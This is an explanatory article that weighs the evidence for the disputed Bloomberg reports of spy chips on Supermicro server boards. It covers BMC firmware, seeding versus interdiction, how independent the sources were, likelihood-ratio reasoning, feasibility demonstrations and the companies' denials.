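# What Would Count as Proof in Disputed Hardware Implant Allegations

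## What is a hardware implant, and what did the two Supermicro reports allege?

A hardware implant is a part secretly added to a device, or altered in it, so that someone other than the owner can spy on or control the device. The best-known public dispute over one concerns Supermicro, a company in San Jose, California, that makes server boards. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on Supermicro boards bound for American companies. In February 2021, the same two reporters, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley, published a second, wider set of allegations. The companies they named denied the story, and nobody has publicly shown an altered board.

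Together, the two reports make about a dozen distinct allegations, several of which do not involve an extra chip. Distinguishing them requires a little knowledge of the components on a server board.

### The parts of a server

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, usually from a rack in a data centre. Its motherboard is the circuit board that connects the processor, memory, disks and network ports. A board like Supermicro's can carry hundreds of chips, and Krebs on Security (2018) pointed out that a single bad chip is enough to subvert the whole product.

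Some of those chips hold firmware, which is software that runs before and beneath the operating system. The most familiar example is the BIOS, the code that initializes the hardware at power-on and then starts Windows or Linux. Because firmware runs first, an intruder who gets into it can tamper with the operating system as it loads. Wiping the disk does not remove the intruder, because the firmware is stored on the device's chips.

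Server boards also carry a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), because administrators cannot walk over to thousands of machines to reboot them. The BMC lets them switch a server on and off remotely, watch its screen, read its temperatures, replace its BIOS and write a new operating system to its disks, even while the server itself is off. Wood (2018), in *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, called the BMC "the most privileged security domain in the system", meaning that someone who controls it can then compromise every other part.

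In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, A. Theodore Markettos, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, explains how a corrupted BMC could compromise a server, using the board model he recognised in Bloomberg's animation. The BMC on that model has a 400 MHz processor, roughly equivalent to a mobile phone's in the mid-2000s, and runs its own copy of Linux from a small memory chip beside it. Because the BMC is used to install operating systems, a corrupted one can interfere with the server's main operating system at start-up. It also acts as a basic graphics card, which puts it on the same internal connection as the server's main processor and potentially lets it read and write large parts of the server's memory while the server is running. It has network access too, so it may be able to send out what it reads.

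The last step is less certain than the others. In the comments below that article, an administrator of computing clusters objected that a well-run data centre puts its BMCs on a network with no route to the internet. Markettos agreed that this part did not fit perfectly, but thought that a BMC could often reach the internet through the server's main network card. Whether it can depends largely on how the board is wired.

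Secure Boot prevents a BMC from running firmware that its maker has not cryptographically signed. According to Wood, the BMC chips that Supermicro bought from ASPEED did not have it in 2018.

### Four kinds of alteration

People discussing the Supermicro case often use "the hack" or "the chip" to mean quite different things, and where to look for evidence depends on which one they mean.

One possibility is a chip that the designers never put on the board. Wood described a version that sits between the BMC and the memory chip holding its firmware, lets most of the data through and changes some of it on the way. An auditor who removed the memory chip and read it would find nothing wrong, because the stored firmware is still genuine. A firmware update would not necessarily fix the problem either. The added chip does leave a physical trace. If the attackers attached it to a finished board, a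 trained inspector would see the wiring, but if they changed the board's design before it was manufactured, Wood thought hardly anyone without the original design files would notice.

Attackers can also leave the parts alone and alter the firmware, which is stored in a memory chip already on the board. eWeek's *A Chip Off the Old Computer* observed that malware stored there can do what Bloomberg's reporters said the tiny chip did. The board looks unaltered under a microscope and X-rays. An examiner finds the change by copying the memory chip's contents and comparing them with a good copy from the maker.

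A subtler alteration is hidden inside a chip's package. The chip has the expected label and position on the board, but the silicon inside is not what the label indicates. A regular commenter on Schneier on Security's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021) suggested two ways to do this: hiding a second piece of silicon in the same package, or substituting a similar chip with extra functions. Neither would show up in a comparison of photographs of two boards. None of the allegations in the table below involves this kind of alteration, though it often comes up in arguments about what a capable state would do.

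Finally, malware can arrive through an update site. The server leaves the factory uncompromised, and months later its owner downloads a malicious file that an intruder has placed on the supplier's support website. The evidence is then in the file, the website's records and the logs of the machine that downloaded it, so examining a newly delivered board would reveal nothing.

Under the definition given at the start, only an added or altered chip counts as a hardware implant. Altered firmware and malicious downloads can give an intruder much the same control, which may be why writers conflate them with implants. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics attributed the Pentagon episode in the 2021 report to "secret chips", but the passage that other commentators quote describes code hidden in the start-up chips already on the machines. Prucková's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*,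 a reference entry for a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, treats all the episodes as one breach with one method, an extra chip the size of a grain of rice, and one suspected group of hackers. Bloomberg's reporters had connected that group with the download at Intel.

### Seeding and interdiction

Equipment can be altered during design or manufacture, which is called seeding, or intercepted and altered on its way to a customer, which is called interdiction. In *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*, Meyer (2018) writes that the documents Edward Snowden leaked showed American intelligence preferring interdiction. Meyer adds that China makes far more hardware than the United States and so has more opportunity to seed.

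Interdiction lets an attacker choose the victim, because the shipment is already addressed to a particular buyer. The attacker handles few machines, and other boards from the same batch stay clean. In seeding, the attacker modifies boards earlier in the supply chain and must get them to the right buyer. Robertson and Riley compared this to throwing a stick into the Yangtze above Shanghai and having it wash ashore in Seattle. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist quoted in their 2018 story, thought they had made it sound too hard. He explained on Securing Hardware that a factory assembles a big customer's order all at once, so an attacker mainly needs to know where and when that happens. The same modification would also work on every board of one model, and perhaps on every board that uses the same BMC.

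The 2018 report alleged tampering at the factory, and part of the 2021 report alleged tampering at an earlier stage, when the firmware was being written.

### The October 2018 report

In Robertson and Riley's account, the story began in 2015 with Elemental, a firm that built video-compression servers on Supermicro boards. Amazon was considering buying Elemental and had outside specialists check its security. Elemental shipped several servers to Ontario, Canada, for testing, according to the timeline in Rayne's *Rattled* (2018), and the testers found a microchip on the boards that was not much bigger than a grain of rice and was not part of the original design. The chips were grey or off-white, varied slightly in size with the board model, and looked like signal conditioning couplers, a common component unlikely to attract attention. Amazon told the US authorities, who opened a secret investigation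 that was still running three years later.

According to the reporters, investigators established that the chips let the attackers open a hidden way into any network containing the machines. By Meyer's summary, the chips could modify a server's operating system so that spies could contact the server and take control of it remotely. Operatives from a unit of the People's Liberation Army had allegedly inserted the chips at the factories of Chinese subcontractors. If so, Supermicro was a valuable target because it sold more server motherboards than almost anyone else, and contractors in China made nearly all of them.

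The reporters also wrote that Apple noticed odd network activity and firmware problems around May 2015, found malicious chips on Supermicro boards that summer and dropped the supplier the following year. They alleged that Amazon had found altered boards in its own data centres in China. *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, a post by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, treats this as a separate allegation from the one about Elemental and denies both. The reporters put the total number of affected firms at almost 30, including an unnamed major bank and several unnamed government contractors.

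In the first half of 2014, intelligence officials also allegedly told the White House that China's military was preparing to put chips into Supermicro boards bound for American companies. The FBI issued no public warning, partly because it did not know who the target was and partly because Supermicro was a large American company.

Robertson and Riley based these allegations on 17 unnamed people. They included six current and former senior national security officials, two people inside Amazon's cloud division and three Apple insiders, a breakdown that accounts for 11 of the 17. The reporters wrote that 17 people had confirmed the manipulation of the hardware "and other elements of the attacks", but the individual claims rested on far fewer sources. FitzPatrick checked the sourcing of individual claims and found two officials behind the statement that a Chinese army unit inserted the chips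 and one behind the figure of almost 30 companies. He also asked whether the government's investigators and Amazon's testers had been looking at the same microchip.

A follow-up later that month alleged another implant, this one inside the network connector of Supermicro equipment at an American telecommunications company. This time, the reporters named their source.

### The February 2021 report

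The second report neither expanded nor withdrew the claims about Apple and Amazon. Hackett (2021) remarked in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* that both companies appeared in it only because they had called for a retraction. Robertson and Riley now presented the 2018 story as part of a longer chain of events and cited more than 50 people, some by name. The technology blog Pixel Envy (2021) quoted and analyzed the main passages, which describe three episodes.

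In the earliest case, the Department of Defense allegedly discovered in 2010 that thousands of its servers were sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that start the machines. According to PC Perspective's *Announcing The Supermicro Spy Chip Sequel* (2021), the code sat in spare memory in the BIOS chips, loaded itself into the server's main memory and then contacted someone outside. Government experts found nothing similar in servers from other makers, but the same odd code appeared in Supermicro machines that different factories had built at different times, so they concluded that it had been added at the design stage. Six former officials said that part of it was in code customised by workers associated with Supermicro. Pixel Envy dates this BIOS manipulation to 2013, three years after the alleged discovery, so it may not be safe to treat the two as a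 single finding.

The Intel episode, from 2014, was of a different kind. Intel's investigators reportedly saw one of the company's Supermicro servers begin communicating with APT 17, a hacking group that the security firm FireEye links to the Chinese government, shortly after the server received a firmware patch from Supermicro's update site. The malware came in a ZIP file from the same site, and the firmware itself had not been altered. The investigators found the malware on one of Intel's thousands of servers and on one other a few months later, which led them to think that the attackers could target individual machines. The reporters added that two steel companies outside the United States had received compromised firmware from the site, in 2015 and 2018.

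Only the remaining episode involves added chips. According to Bloomberg, the FBI detected them on small batches of Supermicro boards in 2014 and then warned a limited number of possible targets. Executives at ten companies and one large municipal utility told Bloomberg they had received such warnings. One of them, Mukul Kumar, had been chief security officer at the chip designer Altera. Wccftech's *Bloomberg Wants You to Believe in Its Mythical Supermicro Spy Chips* quotes him recalling a 2015 briefing about a chip that was "calling home—not to Supermicro but to China". Darren Mott, a retired FBI counterintelligence official, said a colleague had described "an additional little component" to him in October 2018.

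Two other named people gave accounts that may or may not concern the same boards. Mike Janke, a venture capitalist, said that two security companies he advised had examined tampered boards for the government and confirmed the added chips. Mike Quinn, a former Cisco and Microsoft executive, recalled a briefing by US Air Force officials about a chip built into the layers of the board. Schneier on Security quotes him as saying that this was not a case of someone soldering on a part "in his hotel room".

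The report also recounted 2010 court testimony by a former manager of a Marine network centre near Fallujah, who said that Lenovo laptops sold to the US military carried a chip that recorded what users entered and sent it to China. It also described an FBI counterintelligence investigation, beginning around 2012, in which agents monitored the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers under secret surveillance warrants. The investigation has no row in the table below because suspicion of these workers is not by itself an allegation that anyone altered a board.

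### The allegations one by one

The first four rows come from the October 2018 report and the rest from the February 2021 report.

| Allegation | Kind of alteration | Alleged victim | Alleged finder | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elemental servers, 2015 | Added chip | Elemental and its customers | Security testers working for Amazon | Unnamed; one had seen the testers' report, another had seen photographs and X-rays in a later Amazon report |
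| Amazon's data centres in China | Altered boards | Amazon | Amazon | Unnamed |
| Apple servers, 2015 | Added chip | Apple | Apple | Unnamed; three Apple insiders, plus a person familiar with the timeline |
| Wider campaign | Added chip | Almost 30 companies | US investigators | Unnamed; one official for the number |
| Pentagon servers, 2010 | Altered firmware | Department of Defense | Department of Defense | Unnamed; six former officials briefed on the BIOS findings |
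| Intel, 2014 | Malware from an update site | Intel | Intel's investigators | Unnamed; accounts of an Intel presentation |
| Steel companies, 2015 and 2018 | Compromised firmware from the same site | Two companies outside the US | Pixel Envy mentions none | Pixel Envy mentions none |
| FBI warnings | Added chip, small batches | Unspecified | FBI | Executives who received warnings, some named; a named former FBI official who heard from a colleague |
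| Boards examined by two security companies | Added chip | Unspecified | The two companies, unnamed | Named adviser to both |
| Air Force briefing | Added chip within the board's layers | Unspecified | US Air Force, by implication | Named executive who attended |
| Lenovo laptops in Iraq, 2008 | Added chip | US military | US military | Named court witness; three unnamed former officials |

If a laboratory found a working spy chip on one of the Elemental servers, that would establish the first row. It would not show that Apple had found anything, since Apple's machines were different ones in different buildings. It also would not show what the Pentagon's BIOS chips contained in 2010, because that depends on stored code. The Intel row could be true even if no Chinese factory had ever tampered with a board, since a break-in at Supermicro's website would be enough. Likewise, a clean Elemental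 server would leave the likelihood of the ZIP file at Intel almost unchanged.

The rows are not wholly independent. Pixel Envy read the 2021 report as arguing that someone who believes the incidents of 2010, 2014 and 2015 can also trust the ones described in 2018. That reasoning has some merit, because a confirmed operation against one customer would show that the attackers had both the means and the interest. But it would only make another claim more probable, and how much more would depend on what the two have in common. Two rows describing the same kind of chip on the same model of board would support each other much more than a row describing a chip and a row describing a poisoned download.

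A single row can also contain several claims. "Chinese operatives put a spy chip on Elemental's boards" includes the claims that an unexpected part was there, that it was malicious, that it was added at the factory and that a particular army unit was responsible. Board designs go through revisions, as FitzPatrick noted, and schematics are sometimes out of date, so a tester could truthfully report a chip that was missing from them even if the chip was harmless.

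### The likelihood ratio

The usual measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm sounds on 95 per cent of evenings with a fire and 5 per cent of evenings without one. Its likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of a fire before the alarm sounded gives the odds afterwards. If fires break out on one evening in a thousand, the odds rise from 1:999 to 19:999, so the chance of a fire is still a little under 2 per cent, even though the alarm is good evidence. An alarm that sounded equally often with and without a fire would have a ratio of 1 and would not change the odds. The same evidence can have different ratios for different claims. An X-ray showing a foreign chip on an Elemental board might have an enormous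 ratio for the claim in the first row of the table and one very close to 1 for the claim about Intel.

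## How strong is the evidence behind the reports?

Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware specialist quoted in the 2018 story, later went through it line by line and numbered its unnamed sources. His notes, Securing Hardware's *The Big Hack*, list no source who clearly said they had handled an altered board. The two who came closest were one who had read Amazon's outside testers' report on the Elemental servers and one who had seen photographs and X-rays in a later report by Amazon's own security team.

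FitzPatrick suspects that these two supplied most of the story's substance, including how the chips worked, how investigators traced them to four factories, and how a thinner chip was hidden between the layers of a board in China. He is guessing from the wording, since the reporters credited these details to "people" rather than to officials or company insiders.

The other sources had less direct knowledge of the chips, or the story did not show how direct their knowledge was. Three Apple insiders said Apple had found malicious chips, but the story did not explain how they knew, and only one of them said that Apple began removing its Supermicro servers a few weeks later. Six national security officials described the discovery and the investigation, and four of them called Apple a victim, but an official can learn all this from a case file without seeing a chip. ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources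 Raise Questions* tallied the sources and reached sixteen only by including six former Supermicro employees, whom the reporters had cited on the use of Mandarin in the company's offices.

Someone who has seen an X-ray can vouch that the image contained an odd part, but has to trust someone else about which board it came from and what the part did. Patrick Gray, who presents the security podcast Risky Business, faced the same problem with photographs. After the 2018 story broke, he found one person willing to corroborate it, a contact of about 15 years, who showed him photographs of an unlabelled chip. The photographs had supposedly been taken during a teardown of a Supermicro board, but the contact later admitted that they showed different equipment and that the teardown had found no hardware back doors, according to the correction that accompanies Gray and Boileau's *A podcast on Bloomberg's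 absolutely wild Supermicro story*.

Even a genuine image of the right board can mislead. In *Modchips of the State*, the firmware researcher Trammell Hudson (2018) describes how Sophia D'Antoine, working with River Loop Security, took apart a Supermicro board and found a component on a test pad and printed labels that did not match the parts. X-rays showed that the component was an ordinary inductor, a passive part with no processor.

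### Seventeen sources, but how many origins?

Agreement among seventeen people would be overwhelming evidence if each had learned of the chips separately. Independent likelihood ratios multiply, so even a modest ratio of 3 for each person would give a combined ratio of 3 to the power of 17, or about 129 million.

Now suppose that all 17 sources had attended the same government briefing or heard about it. Assume a 90 per cent chance that officials would have given the briefing if they had found altered boards, and a 30 per cent chance if they had only heard that China wanted to make some. The briefing then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of altered boards. The first person to describe it might be lying or muddled, but a second and third make that less likely, and by the seventeenth it is practically certain that the briefing took place. The ratio for the altered boards is still no higher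 than 3, because the sources know nothing about the boards except what officials said at the briefing.

These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, repeating a piece of evidence cannot make it stronger than it was to begin with. If the sources' shared origin was a competent laboratory's report, its ratio might be in the thousands, and one careful reader of that report would be stronger evidence than 17 people from a briefing. The strength of the sources' accounts therefore depends on where their information began, which is very hard for readers to work out because the sources are anonymous.

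The reports may have had more than one origin. People at Apple would not normally see Amazon's security reports, and FitzPatrick found that only government officials connected the two companies' stories. If the Apple insiders knew of spy chips at Apple, that would be a second discovery and would make the case much stronger. FitzPatrick thinks they may have been describing something else, such as malware in BMC firmware or counterfeit parts. Fisher notes in *Q&A: Joe FitzPatrick* that a manufacturer's mistake and a deliberate back door "can look quite similar to the untrained eye".

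*Bloomberg needs to explain the reporting in its hacking story* (Roush, 2018) quotes the media critic Erik Wemple, who heard that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post had each put resources into confirming the story and failed. Pixel Envy's *Bloomberg Is Still Reporting on Their ‘Big Hack’ Story* noted that Bloomberg itself assigned another investigative reporter that November. Rival national security reporters share many contacts, so if 17 people would talk to Bloomberg, one might expect two or three of them to talk to another newsroom. Their silence is some evidence against the story, though sources can also stop talking once a story becomes controversial.

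### Joe FitzPatrick and the familiar details

FitzPatrick had explained to Robertson how implants work in theory, and never claimed to know anything about the alleged attack. He expected the published story to describe how this implant worked, but instead he recognised his own explanations. In a Risky Business interview that the technology blogger John Gruber (2018) transcribed in part, he said he found it surprising that "100 percent of what I described was confirmed by sources".

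FitzPatrick may have guessed right, or the details may have passed from him to the reporters, from them to their sources, and back to the reporters as confirmation. A source who knew only that there was "some chip" might well agree that a fluent account of how it would work sounded right. FitzPatrick had seen an early draft of the paragraph on how the implants manipulated a server, and it didn't mention people familiar with the chips. The published version credited two such people, and he suspects that they only approved the wording.

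In September 2018, Robertson asked FitzPatrick what a signal coupler looked like, and FitzPatrick sent a link to one in an electronics catalogue. FitzPatrick says in 9to5Mac's *One of Bloomberg's sources told them Chinese spy chip story "didn't make sense"* (2018) that the same part then appeared in all the story's images. According to CJR's *Pressure increases on Bloomberg to verify its China hack story* (2018), Bloomberg had no photograph of the alleged chip, and Wemple criticised the magazine for putting a generic chip on its cover.

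Even the position of the chip in Bloomberg's illustration may not be independent evidence. Hudson took it as a sign of proper technical review because it was exactly where he would have put an implant. FitzPatrick says on Securing Hardware that Hudson's assessment was very similar to what FitzPatrick had once said in a conversation about how he would implant a chip. He does not say who he was talking to. If it was the reporters, Hudson was recognising FitzPatrick's thinking, and the match is no evidence of what was on the boards.

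Before publication, FitzPatrick told Robertson that the story did not make sense to him because altering the BMC's firmware would be just as stealthy and far cheaper. He asked whether the reporters were sure that there was an extra part and, if so, that it was malicious.

Bloomberg replied that FitzPatrick was not one of the 17, that his quotation described a hypothetical attack, and that primary sources with "direct knowledge of the compromised Supermicro hardware" had described and confirmed how the implant worked. The first two points are fair, and FitzPatrick's doubts do not show that the chips didn't exist. But "direct knowledge" could mean anything from holding a board to reading about one, and 9to5Mac got no answer when it asked why the details matched his theory so closely. His account mainly gives readers less reason to treat the technical detail as a sign that the sources knew what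 they were talking about.

### Yossi Appleboum and the unnamed telecom company

Unlike the first story, the follow-up of October 2018 had a named source who said his own work had turned up altered equipment. He was Yossi Appleboum, who had worked in Israeli intelligence and ran the security firm Sepio Systems. According to *NSA Cyber Official Asks for First-Hand Accounts of Chip Hacking* (Voskuhl, 2018), he gave Bloomberg documents, analysis and other evidence that a major American telecommunications company had discovered manipulated Supermicro hardware and removed it that August. Bloomberg did not name the company, because Appleboum had signed a nondisclosure agreement with it.

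That makes him, on paper, the best-placed named witness. But readers had no named company to ask and no equipment to examine. He was also describing a different implant, in a network connector at a different company, about three years after the alleged discoveries at Apple and Elemental. Even if he was right, his account supported the first report only indirectly.

Appleboum also objected to how Bloomberg had used his work. On the day the follow-up appeared, he told ServeTheHome, in *Yossi Appleboum on How Bloomberg is Positioning His Research Against Supermicro*, that his firm had found such manipulation in equipment from several vendors, including major American brands, and that he thought Supermicro was innocent. He had no statistics, but his "educated guess" was that most tampering happens after manufacture, because investigators can trace factory tampering back to a name and address.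 In one investigation outside the United States, the culprit had been paid to switch boxes during shipment. The witness with the best access therefore thought interdiction was more likely, whereas the first report had alleged seeding.

His firm sells a way of detecting altered hardware, as commenters under the interview pointed out. He may still be right, but this could make him readier than most to see an ambiguous part as an implant. Network connectors often contain such parts, including small magnetic components and metal housings for shielding. FitzPatrick recalled that a few months earlier people had claimed to find back doors in the network jacks of the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, but the suspicious parts turned out to belong there. However, Hudson notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had an implant that fitted inside a network jack, so the hiding place is realistic.

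### Mike Janke and the people who received briefings

Mike Janke's account of the two security companies he advised would be the most valuable part of the 2021 report if anyone could check it. If he is right, his sources had worked on the tampered boards themselves, and they could not have got the idea from Bloomberg's October 2018 story because the FBI had briefed them early that year.

But the companies were not allowed to speak publicly, so the public has only Janke's general description. It leaves out how many boards they examined, whether both companies had the same ones, and what they compared them with. It also does not establish that either company worked out what the chips did. Finding an extra chip on a board does not prove that the chip is a spying device, and the FBI had already told both companies what it believed was there. Pixel Envy's *Supermicrofragilisticexpialidocious*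 points out that Janke's venture capital firm had funded the security company Dragos, whose chief executive, Robert M. Lee, was a persistent critic of the Bloomberg reporting. Nobody has said that Dragos was one of the two companies. Wccftech quotes Lee as saying that "the burden of proof is on the journalists".

Bloomberg's other named sources in 2021 had heard about the chips from officials. Darren Mott's FBI colleague told him in October 2018, the month Bloomberg published its first story, and Pixel Envy thinks it entirely plausible that the colleague was describing that story. Bloomberg agreed not to disclose the date of Mike Quinn's Air Force briefing, so that briefing could also have been based on the story. Mukul Kumar's briefing could not have been, because he received it in 2015. None of the executives who had received FBI warnings reported finding an altered board, and some blamed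 the FBI for telling them too little.

Quinn describes a chip built into the layers of the board, and one of the 2018 sources had seen pictures of something similar. Either the two people learned of the same device separately, or both descriptions come from the same images or briefing. The device is odd enough that a garbled description is fairly likely. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier on Security, objected that a chip needs power and several connections, and that inserting one in a buried copper track would disturb the track's signals. Hudson adds that the factory's electrical tests would detect such a change unless the attackers altered the tests too.

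### Matt Tait's objection and Bloomberg's defence

Matt Tait, who had worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and on Google's security research team, made the most widely quoted case against the 2021 report. In 9to5Mac's *Former cybersecurity specialist at GCHQ says Bloomberg spy chip story based on misunderstanding* (2021), he argues that none of the impressive-sounding sources had first-hand knowledge and that many were probably not qualified to judge what they had heard. He says the story was too big and the refutations too blunt for "third- and fourth-hand sourcing".

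An examiner who finds something on a board knows it first-hand. The examiner tells an official, who briefs an executive, who tells a reporter. The executive's knowledge is third-hand, or fourth-hand if another official stood in between. At each step someone can drop a "might" or misunderstand a technical word. One commenter on Schneier's blog suggested how that could have produced the whole story. Someone finds malicious code in a BIOS. The next person calls it a malicious chip because the code is stored in a chip, and the person after that assumes somebody added the chip to the board. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA cybersecurity adviser, complained in 2018 that he kept meeting people "who have heard from another person who heard from another person".

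Tait thought a source had misunderstood a defensive briefing, in which the FBI warns companies what China might do to their supply chains. He conceded that it is worth reporting when credible people say they have received such briefings. In a comment quoted by Gruber (2021), he guessed that the story began with a bad firmware update at Supermicro in 2016 and was retold until it became one about tiny chips. That date does not fit well, because Kumar dated his warning to 2015 and, according to the 2021 report, the FBI detected the chips in 2014. Earlier firmware trouble might fit better, and FitzPatrick suggested something similar. Neither version explains Janke's two companies, unless Janke misunderstood them as well.

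In a statement quoted by Fleishman (2018) in *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*, Bloomberg defended its 2018 story by citing more than a year of reporting, more than 100 interviews and 17 individual sources, and noted that it had published the companies' denials in full. Fleishman adds that none of the parties had accused Bloomberg of inventing anything. This is good evidence that the reporters were diligent and that their sources existed, but much weaker evidence that boards were altered, because a hundred interviews can all stem from the same misunderstanding.

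A better defence is that the people who handled the boards could not talk. Janke said this about his two companies, and government investigators would have had similar obligations. First-hand witnesses would probably stay silent whether the story was true or false, so their absence is only weak evidence against it.

Tait challenged Bloomberg to publish any documents it had. Pixel Envy found no photographs of chips or altered boards in the 2021 report, and no indication that anyone had shown any to the reporters. Secrecy law may explain why no government file came out. It is a weaker explanation for the Elemental report, which a private contractor wrote for Amazon as part of a routine check before an acquisition. However, Amazon would have had its own reasons to keep that report confidential.

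### The missing board

In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (November 2018), Schneier found the story plausible but gave two reasons for disbelieving it. First, if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards "en masse", a photograph would already have surfaced. Second, there were easier and less obvious ways to get into the equipment.

The more boards were allegedly altered, the more strongly the absence of any known example counts against the claim. Suppose each altered board had a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming to public attention, perhaps through a curious engineer or a second-hand sale. If 5,000 boards were altered, the probability that none would surface is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. If no boards were altered, that probability is 100 per cent, so the absence of examples is about 150 times as probable if the claim is false. But if only ten boards were altered,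 the probability that none would surface is 99 per cent, and the absence is hardly evidence at all.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and boards do not necessarily surface independently of one another. If the FBI quietly collected a whole batch, none of its boards would surface. Still, River Loop Security (2018) reviewed Supermicro boards to try to verify the claims and knew of nobody who had succeeded, and ServeTheHome reported that the French web host OVH, a large user of the boards, had investigated and found no tampering. According to an administrator of computing clusters who commented on Light Blue Touchpaper, large operators usually retire servers after three to five years. Boards from the alleged campaign, which ended in 2015, should therefore have been leaving data centres just as public interest peaked. Most of them are probably scrap by now, so further years without a discovery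 would add little evidence against the allegations.

The silence is therefore strong evidence against a campaign that ran for two years through four factories and reached almost 30 companies, if it altered boards in bulk. It is much weaker evidence against the "small batches" of the 2021 report, and almost no evidence against the Pentagon and Intel episodes, which did not involve an extra chip to photograph.

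Robinson argued in 2018 that an attacker might need to alter only a handful of boards in a large order. His reasoning was that servers in a data centre are set up to trust one another more than outside machines, so one altered board could infect its neighbours with ordinary malware, and its chip could stay inactive until the buyer had finished testing. Another commenter replied to a similar suggestion in 2021 that even a small special batch would need its own board design and its own settings on the assembly machines, so many factory workers would know about it and have access to the evidence. Schneier's argument about photographs doesn't apply to a targeted attack, but such an attack would still require many people to keep quiet, unless the attackers altered the boards after they had left the factory.

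Schneier changed his mind in February 2021. "I seem to have been wrong," he wrote in a post that quoted Quinn's account of the Air Force briefing. In a comment below the post, he said he had "more than the Bloomberg reporting to go on", because he knew independently that the Defense Department believed the threat was real and was funding research into defences.

Neither reason strengthens the case much. Quinn was repeating what officials had told him, and the Defense Department could sensibly fund defences against an attack that nobody had yet carried out. There was still no photograph of an implant. The allegation had shrunk from a mass campaign to small batches, which does weaken Schneier's 2018 objection, but he did not make that argument. Several security specialists replied that he had been right the first time. One of them, Nicholas Weaver, would not believe the reporters on security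 matters until other outlets confirmed their work.

### What feasibility shows

In 2018, Wood listed "is it possible?" and "did it happen?" as separate questions, and technical research since then has mostly addressed the first.

Hudson went furthest by building an implant, which he presented at the hacker conference 35C3 in December 2018. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, had written that outsiders could hardly make a working one without secret knowledge of the whole board design, but Hudson used public information about standard parts. His implant changed the BMC's data on the way from the memory chip and made the BMC run his code, which only displayed a message. The simulated version worked about half the time. The physical one worked about once in 80 attempts and was too big for the component it would have to hide in. Hudson considered size and reliability to be engineering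 problems.

Theo Markettos made a theoretical case in the Light Blue Touchpaper article. He examined Supermicro's published BMC firmware, found no sign that the BMC would reject a modified version, and worked out how a small implant could lead to control of the server. He concluded that there were "few facts, and much supposition", but that the story seemed plausible. He also addressed the objection that attackers would simply alter the firmware instead, arguing that buyers often update firmware and that an implant could survive the update.

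In 2019, the researcher Monta Elkins took a chip 5 millimetres square from a hobbyist circuit board and soldered it onto the board of a firewall, a device that filters network traffic. Sophos' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019) concluded that such attacks were no longer limited to states. Elkins worked by hand on a finished product, as someone would after intercepting a shipment. His experiment suggests that tampering with intercepted hardware is easy, but it does not show whether anyone could secretly add a chip during a factory's production run.

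According to CJR, Patrick Kennedy of ServeTheHome found parts of Bloomberg's description physically impossible. He and Hudson can both be right, because Kennedy was assessing the attack as Bloomberg described it, while Hudson was testing whether an implant of that general kind could work. Kennedy's objections could be correct even if a real attack took place and the reporters described it inaccurately.

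These demonstrations show that such an implant is possible, but they change very little for someone who already thought so. Hudson's implant would have worked just as often whether or not anyone had tampered with Elemental's servers, so his result has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that someone did. Hudson himself answered with a shrug when his talk reached the question of whether the hack had happened.

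He thought a competent agency's implant should be well concealed, reach only the intended target, and leave a plausible cover story if someone finds it. In his view, interdiction meets all three requirements, while seeding offers only concealment, because a factory makes enormous numbers of boards and usually doesn't know where they will end up. Robinson, by contrast, had argued that with bulk and custom orders the factory would often know the customer or could guess.

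## Why do the denials not settle the matter?

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the October 2018 report as soon as it appeared, and within days American and British officials had sided with them. These denials are evidence against the story, and some are strong evidence, while the reporters' sources offered little first-hand evidence for it. But the denials don't settle the matter, because the companies mostly denied having found a malicious chip, and a chip can sit on a board for years without anyone finding it.

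### What the companies denied

Apple (2018) stated that it had "never found malicious chips, 'hardware manipulations' or vulnerabilities purposely planted in any server" and had never been in contact with the FBI about such an incident. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, used the same verb, saying it had never found "any issues relating to modified hardware or malicious chips" on Supermicro boards in Elemental's systems or its own. It also said it had not taken part in any government investigation. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported that Supermicro, too, said it had "never found any malicious chips" and that no customer had told it of any.

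These answers directly address the allegation by Robertson and Riley that Apple and Amazon found chips and told the authorities. A company can find out whether its own security team made such a discovery. If Apple and AWS were telling the truth, the first three rows of the table of allegations are wrong as reported. Someone could still have altered boards in their data centres without anyone there noticing. How likely that is depends on how the companies had checked their boards.

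### Would their checks have revealed an added part?

Apple said that it routinely inspects servers for security vulnerabilities and updates all their firmware and software before putting them to work. As Apple described them, neither step involves anyone looking at the board. An inspection for vulnerabilities usually compares a machine's software and settings with a list of known flaws, which would not include a secret chip. Updating the firmware might not help either, because an implant between the memory chip and the BMC could alter the new version too. Nicholas Weaver, whom CyberScoop quotes, thought that such a chip would need only two connections.

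George Stathakopoulos, Apple's vice president for information security, described a more useful check in a letter to Congress, which CRN's *Apple Sends Letter To Congress Denying China Hack* printed in full. He wrote that Apple's own tools continuously scan for the kind of outgoing traffic that the altered servers had allegedly sent, and "Nothing was ever found." An implant that reports to its owner must eventually send something, so these scans are real evidence against a chip that was active for months. They are much weaker evidence against a chip that waits for a signal or whose messages resemble ordinary traffic. Stathakopoulos did not say whether the tools also cover the separate network that BMCs often use.

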